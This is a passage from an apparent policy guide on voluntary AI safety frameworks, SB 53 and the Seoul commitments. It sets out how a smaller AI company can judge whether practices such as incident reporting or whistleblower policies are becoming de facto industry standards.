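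Without the voluntary schemes, legislators might have acted sooner or written stricter laws, but nobody can know. SB 53 mostly requires what the leading companies already did, so their frameworks may have made it easier to pass a weak law and harder to pass a strong one. The risk of delay would be greatest if Congress overrode the state laws and left the accord in their place. Some of the six signatories would then have voluntary commitments in place of their current state-law duties, and smaller companies would lose the statutory definitions they can now copy.

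A single company below the thresholds is unlikely to delay regulation by adopting safety practices, because legislators exempted it for its size, not for a promise to behave well. But it should be careful about letting a trade association cite its framework as proof that smaller developers need no rules, since one company's practice isn't evidence of how the others behave.

### How to recognise a de facto standard

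A voluntary practice is working as an industry standard if companies that haven't signed up to it adopt it anyway, or lose something by refusing. The number of signatures is a poor measure of this, because signing is easy and several companies have signed promises that they didn't keep.

| Evidence | What would count | Position for smaller AI companies in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peers | Most developers of similar size follow the practice, including those that never signed anything | Two of the seven smaller Seoul signatories had published frameworks by December 2025 |
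| Buyers | Standard contracts require it, and suppliers without it lose bids | Some buyers want general certificates; little sign of demand for frameworks on severe risks |
| Insurers | Application forms ask about it, and the answer changes the price or the cover | Early examples for AI agents' everyday mistakes |
| Courts | A judge treats it as normal care in a case against a company that never promised it | Still a prediction |
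| Persistence | Companies keep doing it after the promise or the law lapses | Several large developers have weakened their pledges to pause |

By these measures, the safety framework is a legal duty for the largest developers and a matter of choice for smaller ones.

Incident reporting may be becoming standard faster. Moonshot AI disclosed an incident in 2026 even though it is not a named participant in any of the five schemes, and OpenAI set up a regular schedule for disclosures. But Moonshot is only one example from outside the schemes, and publicity after the Hugging Face intrusion may have made staying silent unusually risky that year. If smaller developers are still publishing near misses in 2028, when fewer journalists are asking about them, that would be much stronger evidence that the practice is becoming standard.

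Published whistleblower policies have spread least. By December 2025, only two of the six major developers that AIWI tracked had one. A California startup that keeps its policy private is therefore in the same position as most of the industry. But EU law already requires internal reporting channels, and customers there may come to expect them from American suppliers too.

Each year, the example company should compare its customer contracts, insurance renewal form and any investor questions with the previous year's to see whether a practice is becoming standard. A single request may reflect one cautious lawyer. But if five of the company's ten largest customers require the same test report in their standard terms and won't accept a substitute, the report has become a standard, and the company should budget for it as a cost of staying in the market.
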